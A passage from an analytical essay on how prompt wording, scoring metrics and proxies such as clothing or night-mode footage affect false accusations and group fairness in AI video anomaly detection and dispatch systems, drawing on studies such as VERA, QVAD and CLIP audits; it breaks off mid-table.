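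Wu compares this with research on human juries, in which emotional appeals can make a defendant seem guilty or inconsistent. Some of it has a simpler explanation. In the sample case Wu prints, a woman's partner has died of a stab wound, and the evidence against her is a quarrel that neighbours heard and her fingerprints on a knife from her own kitchen. Her statement that he came at her with a bottle and she reacted supports self-defence, but it also comes close to admitting that she stabbed him. A juror who becomes more confident that she stabbed him after reading it is responding to evidence rather than punishing her for showing emotion.

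The simulated jurors were also harsher towards defendants whose background was opposite to their own and more lenient towards those with a similar one, and their political views affected how severe they were. Telling a model to judge "like a juror" therefore won't set a fixed standard of proof, since the answer will depend on which juror the model plays. The experiment can't show which jurors judged best, because Wu designed the cases to be arguable and they have no correct verdicts. Without correct verdicts, we can't calculate d′ or count the innocent people convicted.

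## Prompts rewritten by automatic optimisation

Instead of choosing a prompt's wording by hand, developers can use prompt optimisation, in which a program rewrites the prompt many times and keeps the version that scores best on labelled examples. The procedure does not favour neutral language, so a prompt that sounds like an accusation will stop sounding like one only if the new wording scores better.

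In *VERA*, Ye, Liu and He (2024) started with the hand-written question "Is there any suspicious person or object that looks unusual in this scene?" Their program replaced it with five questions, the first of which is about people who are "not in their typical positions" or whose activities don't fit "their usual behavior". The change turned an accusatory prompt, which asks the model to confirm or deny suspicion, into one that reads like an evaluative prompt, which asks for an assessment against stated criteria.

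### How VERA finds its questions

VERA uses the same vision-language model in two roles. As the "learner" it judges videos, and as the "optimiser" it rewrites the questions. Only the text of the questions changes, never the model. In the main experiments the model was InternVL2-8B, a small one by current standards, and training went as follows:

1. The program picks two videos from the training part of UCF-Crime and takes eight evenly spaced frames from each.
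2. The learner receives the frames and the current questions, and answers 1 if it finds an anomaly in the video or 0 if it doesn't.
3. The optimiser receives the same frames and questions, the learner's answers and the correct labels. Its instructions are to reason step by step and write a better set of questions.
4. The learner uses the new questions on the next two videos.
5. After every 100 rounds, the program tests the current questions on a tenth of the training videos, which it has held back for this purpose. The set with the highest accuracy wins.

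Suppose the doorstep clip is labelled "normal" in training, and the learner answers 1 because a stranger in the dark looks suspicious. The optimiser detects the error and might drop the word "suspicious" from the prompt. It has no information about why the clip was normal, because the label covers the whole video and includes no reason.

The questions' accuracy on the held-back videos rose and fell three times over 5,000 rounds, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the optimiser getting stuck in a wrong direction for a while. The process didn't settle on a wording, so the final five questions are the best of a few dozen sets that the program checked.

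Some of the sets the optimiser produced were much less neutral, even accusatory, but they scored lower and were discarded. After 100 rounds, the questions were about things like a backpack in a parking lot or someone wearing protective gear in a shop. By round 300, some mentioned loitering. One set, mostly about shops, covered people "loitering or behaving suspiciously inside the store" and people who seemed to be waiting for something.

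The shop questions did much worse than the winning set, with an AUC of 76.67% against 86.55% on the whole UCF-Crime test. Even on the shoplifting videos, they reached only 44.84%, against 72.58%. Ye and colleagues explain that narrow questions make the model miss anomalies. That can't be the full explanation, because a model that missed every theft and flagged nothing else would score 50%. To score lower, the model must have tended to give ordinary frames higher scores than frames showing the theft. Each class has only a handful of test videos, though, so the exact figure doesn't mean much.

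### What the learned questions gained

Ye and colleagues compared four versions of the prompt on UCF-Crime.

| Questions in the prompt | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 78.81% |
| Hand-written, about suspicious persons or objects | 81.15% |
| Learned, but the optimiser never saw the frames | 78.06% |
| Learned, with the frames | 86.55% |

The learned questions beat the hand-written one by 5.4 percentage points. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gain, if any, came from dropping the mention of suspicion, because the prompts also differ in other ways. The learned prompt has five questions instead of one, and Ye and colleagues found that a single learned question did worse than five. The learned questions also cover vehicles, objects and visible damage. UCF-Crime includes explosions and road accidents, for which a question about suspicious persons is not much use. A cleaner test would put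 the word "suspicious" back into the five learned questions and change nothing else.

The wording of the questions also contributed less to VERA's performance than the processing of the model's answers. VERA divides a test video into overlapping ten-second segments, and the model answers 1 or 0 for each. With the learned questions, these raw answers had an AUC of 76.10%. Averaging each answer with those for similar-looking segments of the same video added 8.43 points, and smoothing the scores over time added about one more.

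The last step lowers the scores towards the beginning and end of the video, which adds another point. Under the published formula, a frame at either end keeps about 61% of the score it would get in the middle. This presumably helps because people who upload footage of a crime tend to leave a little ordinary footage before and after it. Footage from a doorbell camera that runs all night isn't centred on a crime, so this part of the gain would probably disappear in live use.

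The learned questions also travelled poorly.

| Source of the questions | Where they were used | AUC | AUC with questions learned there |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | InternVL2-40B, a larger version | 85.24% | 86.72% |
| InternVL2-40B | InternVL2-8B | 80.43% | 86.55% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, another company's model | InternVL2-8B | 81.37% | 86.55% |
| XD-Violence, a set of violent film and online clips | UCF-Crime | 80.42% | 86.55% |
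| UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | 86.26% | 88.26% |

Three of the five transfers scored within a point of the hand-written question's 81.15%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the larger model's questions were too grammatically complex for the smaller one. Whatever the reason, the optimiser found wording that suits a particular model and collection of videos. A shop that copied VERA's questions into a different model could easily do no better than with the old question about suspicious persons.

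In a September 2026 comparison in *PARSEE-VAD* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), only one method listed as training-free had a higher AUC on UCF-Crime than VERA, reaching 87.29%. But Wang and colleagues also reached 84.87% by asking a newer small model, Qwen3.5-9B, simply to choose between "Normal" and "Abnormal". They calculated the score from the model's probabilities for the two answers and didn't use VERA's processing, so this result isn't strictly comparable with VERA's. Still, elaborate questions may help less with newer models.

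### Whose usual behaviour?

VERA's learned questions don't presuppose guilt, but the phrase "their usual behavior" presupposes that the people on screen have a usual way of behaving. The model can't answer the question without information about that behavior, and eight frames of a stranger don't show it. The model has to fall back on a general norm, learned from its training data, for how people behave in such places. The prompt doesn't state this norm, and the householder can't inspect it.

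For the visitor at the door, the old question amounts to whether a person with papers looks suspicious, and the new one to whether a doorstep at night is a typical position for a person. Anyone who finds it odd to stand at a stranger's door after dark will judge the visitor suspicious and the position atypical, while a night-shift courier would do neither.

The model applied this norm in one of the paper's examples, a video from the road accident class in which a truck crashes into a train. It flagged the crash, but also an earlier scene of people crossing a street, because one of them was running and was "not in a typical position". Ye and colleagues consider this consistent with common sense about anomalies. They identify the crash as the main anomaly in the video, so the model seems to have flagged the earlier scene because a pedestrian was in a hurry.

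The optimiser also learned a norm from the labels. UCF-Crime counts arrests as anomalies, so during training an answer of 0 for a video of a lawful arrest was an error to correct. In the example Ye and colleagues discuss at most length, a man tries to steal money from laundromat washing machines, and the police find and arrest him. VERA's score rises gradually to nearly 1 as they do so. Ye and colleagues present this as evidence that the system works, and by the benchmark's labels it does, but the score would presumably have been just as high if the police had arrested the wrong man.

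The fifth learned question is about "unusual sounds or noises", although the model receives only still frames. The optimiser had no sound either, so no training example could have shown that this question was useful. The program accepts or rejects the questions as a set, so a useless question can be kept if the other four are good. It still affects the explanations. For an uneventful video of an airport hallway, the model's explanation included a claim that there were no unusual sounds. The model was right to raise no alarm, but it had no audio to support that claim, and it might also report a scream without evidence.

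### What the optimiser's score rewards

The program chose VERA's questions by their accuracy on the held-back videos. Because the training videos are split almost evenly between anomalous and normal ones, this method gives a false accusation about the same weight as a missed crime. Under the old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, a false accusation would count ten times as much.

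In an invented example, the program tests two sets of questions on 100 anomalous and 100 normal videos. Set A misses 5 anomalies and wrongly flags 25 normal videos. Set B misses 25 anomalies and wrongly flags 5 normal videos. Both sets are 85% accurate, so the program would rate them equally, even though set A wrongly flags five times as many normal videos.

Ye and colleagues report AUC for the finished system, but that doesn't fix this, because AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off for an alarm. Also, only about 8% of the frames in UCF-Crime's test videos are anomalous, and many of the others may show nobody at all. A system's AUC improves when it ranks an empty corridor below a shooting, but that doesn't test how it treats innocent people.

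AUC also does not depend on which innocent people get the high scores. If one innocent person scores 70 and another scores 10, swapping their scores leaves the AUC unchanged, even if the 70 always goes to someone from the same neighbourhood. An optimiser that maximises accuracy or AUC could therefore produce questions that are polite and effective but unfair, and the unfairness would not show in its score.

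A developer could change what is rewarded, for instance by having the program discard any set of questions that flags more than 1% of normal videos and choose the best of the rest. This wouldn't make the wording more neutral, but it would steer the optimiser away from questions that often flag innocent people.

### Putting the crimes back in

Yao and colleagues, by contrast, added the names of offences to their prompts. They had several versions of ChatGPT and Gemini write short, medium and long prompts from the same instructions, then tested each prompt with and without a line listing the dataset's anomaly classes, such as fighting and theft. The prompts were written automatically but not optimised, because no program revised them in response to errors.

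They summarised the results with F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. The table shows the prompt with the best result on three-second clips from ShanghaiTech, a surveillance dataset.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the class names | 100% | 4.46% | 0.09 |
| With the class names | 81.16% | 53.33% | 0.64 |

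Yao and colleagues highlight the rise from 0.09 to 0.64. This overstates the effect of listing the class names, because another prompt scored 0.29 without them. The best score therefore roughly doubled, from 0.29 to 0.64. On a second dataset, CHAD, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.48.

For every 100 anomalous clips, the prompt with the list detects 53 instead of 4 and raises about 12 false alarms instead of none. A security company would probably accept that trade-off, but live footage would produce more false alarms for each anomaly detected, because anomalies are rarer there.

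The list may have had two effects. Yao and colleagues describe it as shifting the model's decision boundary, which in signal detection theory means lowering the criterion. But the list also showed the model what the dataset's creators regarded as an anomaly, which could have improved the model's d′, its ability to tell anomalous clips from normal ones. Precision and recall alone can't separate these effects, because that requires the false positive rate, which can't be calculated without the number of normal clips.

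This result seems to conflict with VERA's, where shop questions that named specific things to look for made the model worse. The reason may be that those questions replaced general ones, whereas Yao and colleagues kept a general definition of an anomaly and added the complete list of classes. They also used a different model.

Accusatory wording may affect the number of alarms more than the ranking of scores. LAVAD, a system that Luca Zanella and colleagues published in 2024, uses one kind of model to describe video frames and a language model to score the descriptions. The scoring prompt can ask the language model to take the role of a law enforcement agency. In tests on UCF-Crime, adding that role raised the AUC by about one percentage point, while changing "suspicious activities" to "suspicious or potentially criminal activities" made almost no difference. A police role that raised every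 score equally would not change the AUC, so this test can't show whether the role led to more accusations.

*VADTree* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scoring question with the words "potentially criminal" and without the police role. It also gives the model that describes the video a list of warning signs, written by a language model, for each of UCF-Crime's 13 classes. The signs of burglary include "Masked/dark-clothed individuals", backpacks and unlit buildings at night. The signs of shoplifting include loitering near shelves and glancing around nervously. If the visitor at the door wears a dark coat and carries a rucksack, a model given this list is likely to mention both.

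These criteria are explicit, unlike "typical" and "usual", so a critic can object to a specific one, such as the line about dark clothes. But they are also a list of stereotypes written by a machine, and they were used without checking how many innocent people match them. Removing the list lowered the full system's AUC from 84.74% to 83.08%. Li and colleagues didn't test the entries individually, so it is unclear whether the line about dark clothes contributed to that difference.

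### Follow-up questions

VERA fixes its questions before it processes a new video. *QVAD* (Bekit, Karim and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write new questions for each clip. First, a small vision-language model describes eight frames neutrally. It is instructed to report only what is clearly visible and not to interpret intent. The language model receives this description, but not the frames, and estimates the probability of an anomaly. If the estimate is below 70%, it writes a follow-up question, which the vision-language model answers from the same frames. There are at most two follow-ups.

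The prompts that follow the description are not neutral. For UCF-Crime, the language model is instructed to look for "CRIMES or HAZARDOUS ANOMALIES", but also to be conservative, because normal activity is far more common. The stated purpose of its questions is to clarify whether criminal activity is occurring. Bekit and colleagues evidently saw the danger, since another instruction forbids questions that would force the other model to hallucinate a crime.

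One example comes from UCF-Crime's stealing class. The description mentions a person beside the open driver's door of a white car, holding a long thin object. The language model describes this as ambiguous and classifies the clip as normal. It then generates the question "Is the person deliberately attempting to open or manipulate the door?" The answer is no. Its next question is "Is the object being inserted into the vehicle?" The answer is yes, with the added remark that the movements are deliberate. The language model then reclassifies the clip as anomalous on the grounds that this suggests theft or vandalism.

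According to the dataset's label, the second question corrected the system's mistake. But an owner putting an umbrella on the passenger seat would also be inserting an object into a vehicle. The question's wording is fairly neutral, and the "yes" may well be accurate. The accusation comes from what the language model infers from that answer.

Questioning ends early if the estimate reaches 70%, but never because the estimate is low. A clip that looks innocent at first always gets two more questions, and each can add to the risk of a false alarm, much as bundling several accusations into one question does. If a clip looks criminal at first, there are no more questions that might clear the person in it. The clips also overlap in time, and each frame takes the highest estimate of any clip that contains it.

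QVAD's follow-up questions can lower a middling estimate as well as raise it. Bekit and colleagues give the example of using them to tell whether someone is exercising or fleeing. On UCF-Crime, the AUC rose from 77.23% without follow-ups to 82.18% with one and 84.28% with two. Simply becoming readier to say yes about every clip wouldn't produce such a rise, so the questions do extract useful information. On XD-Violence, where the violence is usually obvious, they made hardly any difference. Neither the AUC nor the examples show how many innocent clips crossed the 70% line after a second or third look.

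Another example seems to use the same laundromat video as VERA's. The description mentions one person sitting on the floor and two others standing over them. The language model generates a question about whether the seated person is being restrained or threatened, the answer is yes, and the model's verdict is that physical restraint "meets criteria for Assault". If the two people standing are the police, the system has treated the officers as the attackers and the arrested man as the victim. Bekit and colleagues count this as a success because the video is labelled "anomalous" and the verdict matches, so a benchmark of this kind can't penalise a system for accusing the wrong person.

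### Neutral words, neutral criteria, neutral results

People can mean at least three things when they call a prompt neutral. Its **words** are neutral if it doesn't mention guilt, criminality or suspicion. Its **criteria** are neutral if it defines a yes by what people visibly do, so that two careful viewers would apply it the same way to anyone. Its **results** are neutral if it rarely flags innocent people and doesn't flag any group of them much more often than another.

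| Prompt | Does it name crime or suspicion? | Does it state what would count? | Measures reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA, hand-written | Yes | No | AUC |
| VERA, learned | No | No, it relies on "typical" and "usual" | AUC, average precision |
| Yao and colleagues, with class names | Yes | Partly, by listing classes | Precision, recall, F1 |
| VADTree's warning signs | Yes | Yes, but dark clothes count | AUC, average precision |
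| QVAD's instructions for UCF-Crime | Yes | Partly, with examples such as punches and weapons | AUC |

Average precision, which appears twice in the table, summarises precision over all possible cut-offs. Like AUC, it does not determine which cut-off to use for the alarm.

Neutral wording is the easiest of the three to achieve and guarantees the least. It can even lead a model to answer a question that it would have refused in a blunter form. VERA's learned questions are neutrally worded but do not specify the criteria, so the model has to supply its own.

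Wang and colleagues show that the reverse is also possible. After the model chooses between "Normal" and "Abnormal", their system can ask it whether people are in forceful physical contact, such as hitting, pushing or restraining. The prompt uses the words "suspicious" and "criminal" only to tell the model not to judge whether the scene is either. It also lists actions that don't count, including running, gathering and pointing, so VERA's hurrying pedestrian would not be flagged.

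A companion question is about physical events involving objects, such as damaging something or carrying property away. The correct answer is yes for the neighbour who collects a parcel by agreement, and this isn't a false accusation because the question is only about a movement. Yes would also be the correct answer to the question about contact when an officer restrains a suspect. The system then feeds these answers into an anomaly score, and the distinction between a movement and an offence is lost again unless the person reading the score remembers it. Wang and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that a score should not be taken as a finding of "intent or culpability".

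The additional questions didn't harm the ranking. The AUC on UCF-Crime was 84.87% with the choice between "Normal" and "Abnormal" alone and 85.15% with the full system, which also carries some evidence over from one moment to the next. So a developer can apparently ask about visible acts, and forbid speculation about crime, without lowering AUC. But the system asks about contact and objects only when a clip already leans towards "Abnormal", so whose conduct gets a closer look still depends on a vague first question with no stated criteria.

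Careful wording doesn't show that a prompt produces neutral results. Testing for that requires footage of many innocent people, a fixed cut-off and a count of who gets flagged. Yao and colleagues come closest to doing this because they report precision, which reflects false alarms, but they don't break their figures down by who was in the clips.

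## Who is wrongly accused: fairness across groups

The system will flag some innocent people however a developer words the prompt. Whether it does so fairly depends on who those people are and how fairness is defined. An honest customer wants to be no more likely to be stopped than other honest customers. A guard wants alerts to be equally reliable no matter whom they concern. Both wishes are reasonable, but a system usually can't satisfy both.

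### Three tests of a fair accusation

The honest customer wants **equal false positive rates**, meaning that innocent people in every group run the same risk of being flagged. The guard wants **equal precision**, meaning that a flag is equally likely to be correct for every group. Researchers often use another test, an **unchanged verdict**, which requires the model to give the same answer about the same conduct when only the person's group changes.

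To see why equal false positive rates and equal precision conflict, suppose a system checks 1,000 clips of people from group A and 1,000 from group B. In both groups it catches 80% of thefts and flags 5% of innocent clips. Group A's clips contain more thefts, but that needn't reflect how the two groups behave, since the shop may have saved clips of group A mainly when something had happened.

| | Group A | Group B |
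|---|---|---|
| Clips with a theft | 100 | 20 |
| Thefts flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Innocent clips | 900 | 980 |
| Innocent clips flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Precision | 64% | 25% |

Innocent people are equally likely to be flagged in both groups, but three out of four flags in group B are wrong. To raise group B's precision to 64% without missing more thefts, the developer would have to cut that group's false alarms from 49 to 9. Innocent people in group A would then be flagged at more than five times the rate of innocent people in group B.

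The conflict follows from the formula for precision. If p is the share of clips with a theft, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

When r and f are the same for both groups but p differs, precision must differ too. A perfect system is an exception because it has no false alarms, so its precision is always 100%. A developer could also equalise both measures by letting recall differ, but in this example the system would have to miss at least 82% of group A's thefts.

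For accusations, equal false positive rates seem more important than equal precision, because the false positive rate is the risk that an innocent person will be flagged. Precision matters more to the guard, who has to decide how to approach a flagged customer. Both measures depend on the clips being labelled correctly. If labellers mistake innocent members of group A for thieves, the system's false accusations against those people count as correct flags.

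The unchanged-verdict test needs no such labels, since it only compares the model's answers with each other. But a model that accuses everyone passes the test. A model that reacts to the clothes one group tends to wear also passes if the researcher changes only the person's skin color.

### Emergency calls with one detail changed

Changing a single detail in a written account is easy. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, by Guey, Zhang and colleagues, does this with 15 pairs of invented emergency calls, five pairs each for religious appearance, gender and race. In the religion pairs, one version mentions a turban, hijab, kufi or Muslim name and the other doesn't. In the race pairs, one version describes the suspect as a Black man and the other gives no race. The gender pairs compare a woman with a man.

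Eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, rated the urgency of each call on a five-step scale adapted from one that US dispatchers use. Step 1 means no officer needs to come, and step 5 means an immediate specialised response is needed. Each model rated each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, with small variations in how the caller began and ended the call, for a total of 19,800 ratings.

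Six of the pairs describe violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking. In these, the group shifted the average rating by only 0.015 steps. In the other nine pairs, which include loitering, an abandoned bag and a stolen bicycle, the average shift was 0.207 steps. A single model's rating of a call shifted by half a step or more in 34 of 330 cases, all from those nine pairs.

Guey and colleagues seem to have drawn the line between clear and ambiguous calls after seeing the results, so the very small p-values they report for the difference are weaker evidence than they would otherwise be. The explanation is still convincing. The scale's definitions put violence in progress at step 4, and every model followed them. The definitions don't specify how urgent it is when a man has stood near a monument for half an hour, so other things can influence the rating.

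The average shift also depended on the type of cue and on the language. These figures ignore the direction of the shift.

| Cue | Both languages | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.193 | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.117 | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.082 | 0.109 | 0.055 |

An audit in English alone would have found only half of the gender effect that appeared in Mandarin. The ranking of the three cues is less certain, because each was tested with different stories. The religion calls include one about a man who leaves a backpack in a subway station, which invites a stereotype about terrorism, while the race calls include ones about a bicycle theft and a drunk outside a bar. Guey and colleagues suggest instead that developers may have worked harder on racial bias, or that a turban is a more specific cue than the words "Black man", but they acknowledge that their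 data can't show which explanation is right.

The shifts were often the opposite of what a stereotype would predict. Signs that the man with the abandoned backpack was Muslim raised the urgency by 0.385 steps in English and 0.227 in Mandarin. Similar signs for the man at the monument lowered it by 0.233 and 0.261 steps. Much of that drop came from Claude, which lowered the urgency by 1.667 and 2.000 steps. The monument story accounts for about 85% of Claude's average religious shift, so Claude ranks second for bias overall largely because it treated a Muslim man as less of a threat.

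When a caller reported being followed home, describing the follower as a Black man lowered the urgency by 0.220 steps in English. The drop in Mandarin was half as large and could be due to chance. In the call about the drunk outside the bar, the same description raised the urgency slightly in English, by 0.116 steps. Women who reported being followed got higher priority than men, by 0.267 steps in English and 0.368 in Mandarin.

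A lower rating isn't necessarily fairer. It may spare the man at the monument an encounter with armed officers, but it means slower help for someone being followed. The audit has no correct ratings to compare against, so it can't show whether a particular shift introduced an error or corrected one. Its race pairs also compare a version that includes a description with one that doesn't. Adding a version with a white man would have shown whether the models responded to race or just to the presence of a description.

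The shifts appeared even though the prompt included an instruction to base the rating "exclusively on what happened, what is currently happening" and whether there was a suspect or immediate danger. Developers of camera software therefore can't assume that telling a model to judge only the conduct will prevent them.

How the caller speaks could also matter. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), by Hofmann and colleagues, reports that language models judge people partly by their dialect, even when nobody mentions race. The dispatch audit lists the caller's speech among the likely sources of bias but doesn't vary it. A silent doorbell clip avoids this problem, but adding a transcript of the visitor's speech would bring it back.

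### Why ambiguity matters more on video

The case of the visitor with the papers is much more like that of the man at the monument than the stabbing. The same is true of most people a shop camera flags for lingering near a shelf or moving a hand towards their coat. If the pattern from the emergency calls carries over to video, group membership will matter most in the scenes these systems usually judge.

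A bias that disappears when the evidence is clear would also affect mostly innocent people. They rarely appear to be committing an obvious crime such as a stabbing, but nearly everyone sometimes does something ambiguous, such as standing on a doorstep or putting a hand in a pocket.

Video has the further disadvantage that it usually shows a person's skin colour, dress and sex, whether or not they are relevant, whereas the writer of a transcript can leave out the suspect's race. A vague prompt, such as one about "usual" behaviour, adds more ambiguity.

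### What models read into faces

The oldest evidence on crime labels comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture fits each label on a list. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 10,000 photographs of faces. The labels were 14 combinations of race and sex, four non-human terms such as "gorilla", and "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". A picture of a face doesn't show a crime, so any crime label CLIP chose was unfounded, and the rate at which it chose them is in effect a false positive rate.

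| Race category in the dataset | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave crime labels to men more often than to women (16.5% against 9.8%) and, more surprisingly, to white faces most often. The labels compete, so the result also depends on how well the harmless ones fit. Web captions rarely mention that a white man is white, so "white man" may fit a white face poorly enough for "criminal" to fit better, though this is a guess. The non-human labels can't explain the gap between Black and white faces, because it remains when one leaves out the faces that received them (19% of Black faces against 26% of white faces).

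CLIP gave crime labels to about 18% of people under 20, compared with 12% of those aged 20 to 60. Agarwal and colleagues then added the label "child" to the list and ran the same model on the same faces. Among those aged 10 to 19, the share given either a crime label or a non-human one fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. Adding a label for an ordinary visit might similarly help a camera system whose list of crimes lacks one.

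Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, found a much clearer difference by skin tone, but in insults rather than accusations. They matched faces cropped from videos to about 1,000 everyday labels. A result counted as harmful if most of the five best-fitting labels were apes, monkeys, pigs or cockroaches. On average across the models, this happened for 72.9% of people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with lighter skin. BLIP-2, which did better than CLIP on standard vision tests, had lower rates (44.5% and 6.7%), but the ratio between them was larger.

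These labels show that a model can perform better on ordinary tests without being fairer, though they don't show that the models would call anyone a thief. The finding also matters beyond CLIP, because some chat models that accept pictures use CLIP to convert the pictures into numbers.

Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether four such chat models would describe people as criminals. They used an image generator to make sets of four nearly identical pictures, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Ten of the scenes could look criminal, such as someone opening a window or wearing a ski mask. For each of these, the models had to choose between a criminal and an innocent description, such as burglar or home-owner.

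None of the four models chose the criminal description significantly more often for Black people than for white people. With only ten scenes, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The same pictures produced more bias when the prompts didn't mention crime. Fraser and Kiritchenko asked the models to describe the picture, write a story about it or speak as the person in it, and found clear bias against Black men or women in three of the ten scenes. All four models used crime-related words about a Black man in a prison jumpsuit, but none did for the white woman in the same outfit. One had her say that her orange suit made her feel "like a hard worker and professional". More seriously, when the person pictured with a baseball bat or a ski mask was Black, one model added a gun that wasn't there.

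The pattern had exceptions. Three models also used crime-related words for the white man in the jumpsuit, and one described only the white man as suspicious in the ski mask. The comparison of words is more a close reading than a statistical test. The pattern should still worry anyone who treats a neutral request as the safe option. A developer who had tried only the blunt question would have concluded that these models had no racial bias about crime, and might have used them to write descriptions for a camera app.

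Bias can also make a model overlook violence. *Leveraging Vision Language Models for Understanding and Detecting Violence in Videos*, by Avellaneda Gonzalez, Matsukawa and Suzuki, quotes a BLIP-2 answer that two girls are fighting but there is no violence "because they are girls". This single example doesn't show how often such errors occur. Overlooking violence doesn't accuse anyone, but it could leave the person being hit without help.

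### Newer models and video

Two benchmarks from 2025 test fairness on video, but neither reports a test of accusations in its main fairness results. One of them, *VMDT*, by Potter, Wang and colleagues, tested 19 models on decisions such as hiring. All 19 favoured Black candidates over white and Asian ones, and larger models did so more strongly. Asian candidates fared worst with most models.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, tested 23 models. The models tended to stereotype people by visible sex or age when asked about jobs and social roles, and adding information in the text helped only a little. GPT-4o came 21st on one of the benchmark's two fairness rankings and third on the other, so which model is fairest depends heavily on the task. Results on model size also differ between benchmarks.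 In this one, larger models generally handled sensitive characteristics better, although design and training mattered more.

The hiring results don't imply that a camera using one of these models would favour Black visitors. Discrimination is a more obvious risk when a model chooses between job candidates than when it describes a stranger in a doorway, so developers have had more reason to train models to avoid it in hiring. That could explain why explicit decisions sometimes show a reversed bias while stories and descriptions show the familiar one, but the studies used different models and tasks, and none was designed to test this explanation.

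### Clothes, places and the time of day

A system can treat groups unequally without detecting anyone's group if it reacts to a proxy, a feature more common in one group than in another. Suppose it flags 10% of innocent people in dark hooded tops and 2% of other innocent people. If 60% of group A and 20% of group B wear such tops, it flags 6.8% of innocent people in group A and 3.6% in group B. Changing a person's skin tone in the video would not change any verdict, so finding the disparity requires counting false positives by group.

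The warning signs in VADTree's prompt for burglary, which include dark clothes and backpacks, are proxies of this kind. The neighbourhood, which affected some models' advice about doorbell videos, is another. Removing all proxies isn't a solution, because some of them are also evidence. For example, wearing a ski mask on a warm evening is some evidence of a person's intentions, while wearing a headscarf is not.

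The time of day is a proxy for the kind of work people do. Couriers, cleaners and nurses come and go in the dark more often than office workers, and in many places they also differ from them in income and ethnicity. The models' advice on whether to call the police about doorbell clips depended strongly on whether it was dark, and an August 2026 audit suggests that specialised anomaly detectors have a similar weakness.

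That audit, *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Abdulaziz and Bondarev, 2026), scored only the normal parts of UCF-Crime videos, so the kind of recording should have made no difference. Yet every detector tended to give higher anomaly scores to greyscale footage, most of which comes from cameras in night mode. In randomly chosen pairs of one greyscale and one colour video, the greyscale video scored higher 53% to 83% of the time, depending on the detector. Sharper footage and indoor scenes also scored higher. Scores varied by type of location too, but which locations scored higher depended on the detector.

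These detectors were trained for the task, unlike chat models given a prompt, and the audit has no information about the people in the videos. Abdulaziz and Bondarev found that most of the effects hardly changed the detectors' AUC, because they raised the scores of normal and anomalous footage alike. Colour was the main exception. When they compared greyscale footage only with greyscale footage and colour only with colour, the average AUC fell by 2.7 percentage points, and one detector's fell by 6.9.

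An effect that does not change the AUC can still harm people once there is a cut-off. Suppose darkness adds 10 points to every score and the alarm sounds at 50. At night, a burglar's score rises from 70 to 80 and an innocent visitor's rises from 45 to 55. The burglar still ranks above the visitor, so the AUC is the same, but the visitor now sets off the alarm.

A detector can also get a high AUC by recognising the sort of place where the crime videos were filmed, because the usual test compares moments from different videos. DSANet scored 89.4% on that test but only 69.8% when it had to pick out the anomalous part within each video. Abdulaziz and Bondarev warn that a camera in a place that resembles the crime videos could produce permanently raised anomaly scores. Everyone who lives or works there would then face more false alarms, whatever they did.

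### Hiding the face, or everything but the pose

Hiding people's faces before the model receives the frames might help, and there is a little evidence for this. When the people filmed by Hazirbas and colleagues wore face masks, the models gave far fewer of the animal labels, presumably because they had relied on the mouth and nose. But the models in that test received only cropped faces. A doorbell camera also films hands, hair, clothes and build, all of which can reveal a person's group. And if the software covers faces with something that looks like a mask, the covering itself may look like a sign of burglary.

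A more radical approach discards the picture and keeps only the person's pose. For *Exploring Pose-Based Anomaly Detection for Retail Security*, Rashvand, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues (2025) worked with a shop in the United States to collect 155 videos from six cameras, including 43 of real shoplifting. They used software to reduce each person to 17 points, such as the shoulders, elbows and knees. They then trained three existing detectors only on normal shopping and tested whether they could pick out the thefts as deviations from it.

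The best detector reached an AUC of only 67.5%. At the cut-off where both error rates are equal, it would miss 39% of the frames that show a theft and flag 39% of the normal ones. In one false alarm, a customer took a phone out of a pocket. A stick figure doesn't include the phone, so the detector couldn't distinguish this from someone handling stolen goods.

Rashvand and colleagues argue that poses address concerns about bias, but they don't compare error rates between groups. Poses omit skin colour and clothing but retain height, gait and posture, which vary with age, sex and disability. A detector that has learned how most customers move could flag a customer with a limp or a tremor as abnormal. Nor can readers compare error rates using the published data, because the process that protects customers' privacy also removed the information needed to compare groups. Even if the error rates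 were equal, wrongly flagging 39% of normal frames in every group would hardly be fair.

### Testing wording and group together

None of these studies directly tests whether the gap between groups is smaller with an evaluative prompt than with an accusatory one. Fraser and Kiritchenko come closest, since they used both closed questions about crime and open requests on the same pictures, but they didn't measure the two sets of responses on a common scale.

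A direct test could have actors from two groups perform the same short scenes in the same clothes, in front of the same camera. Most scenes would be innocent but ambiguous, such as waiting at a door with papers, and the rest would be staged thefts. The model would judge every clip with an accusatory prompt ("Is this person a criminal?") and with an evaluative one ("Does this person take something from the doorstep?"). Each group would need several actors, because otherwise one actor's nervous manner might be mistaken for an effect of race. Generated videos would be cheaper, but the generator might add stereotypes, as image models did when asked for people with a criminal record.

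Suppose the false positive rates came out like this:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
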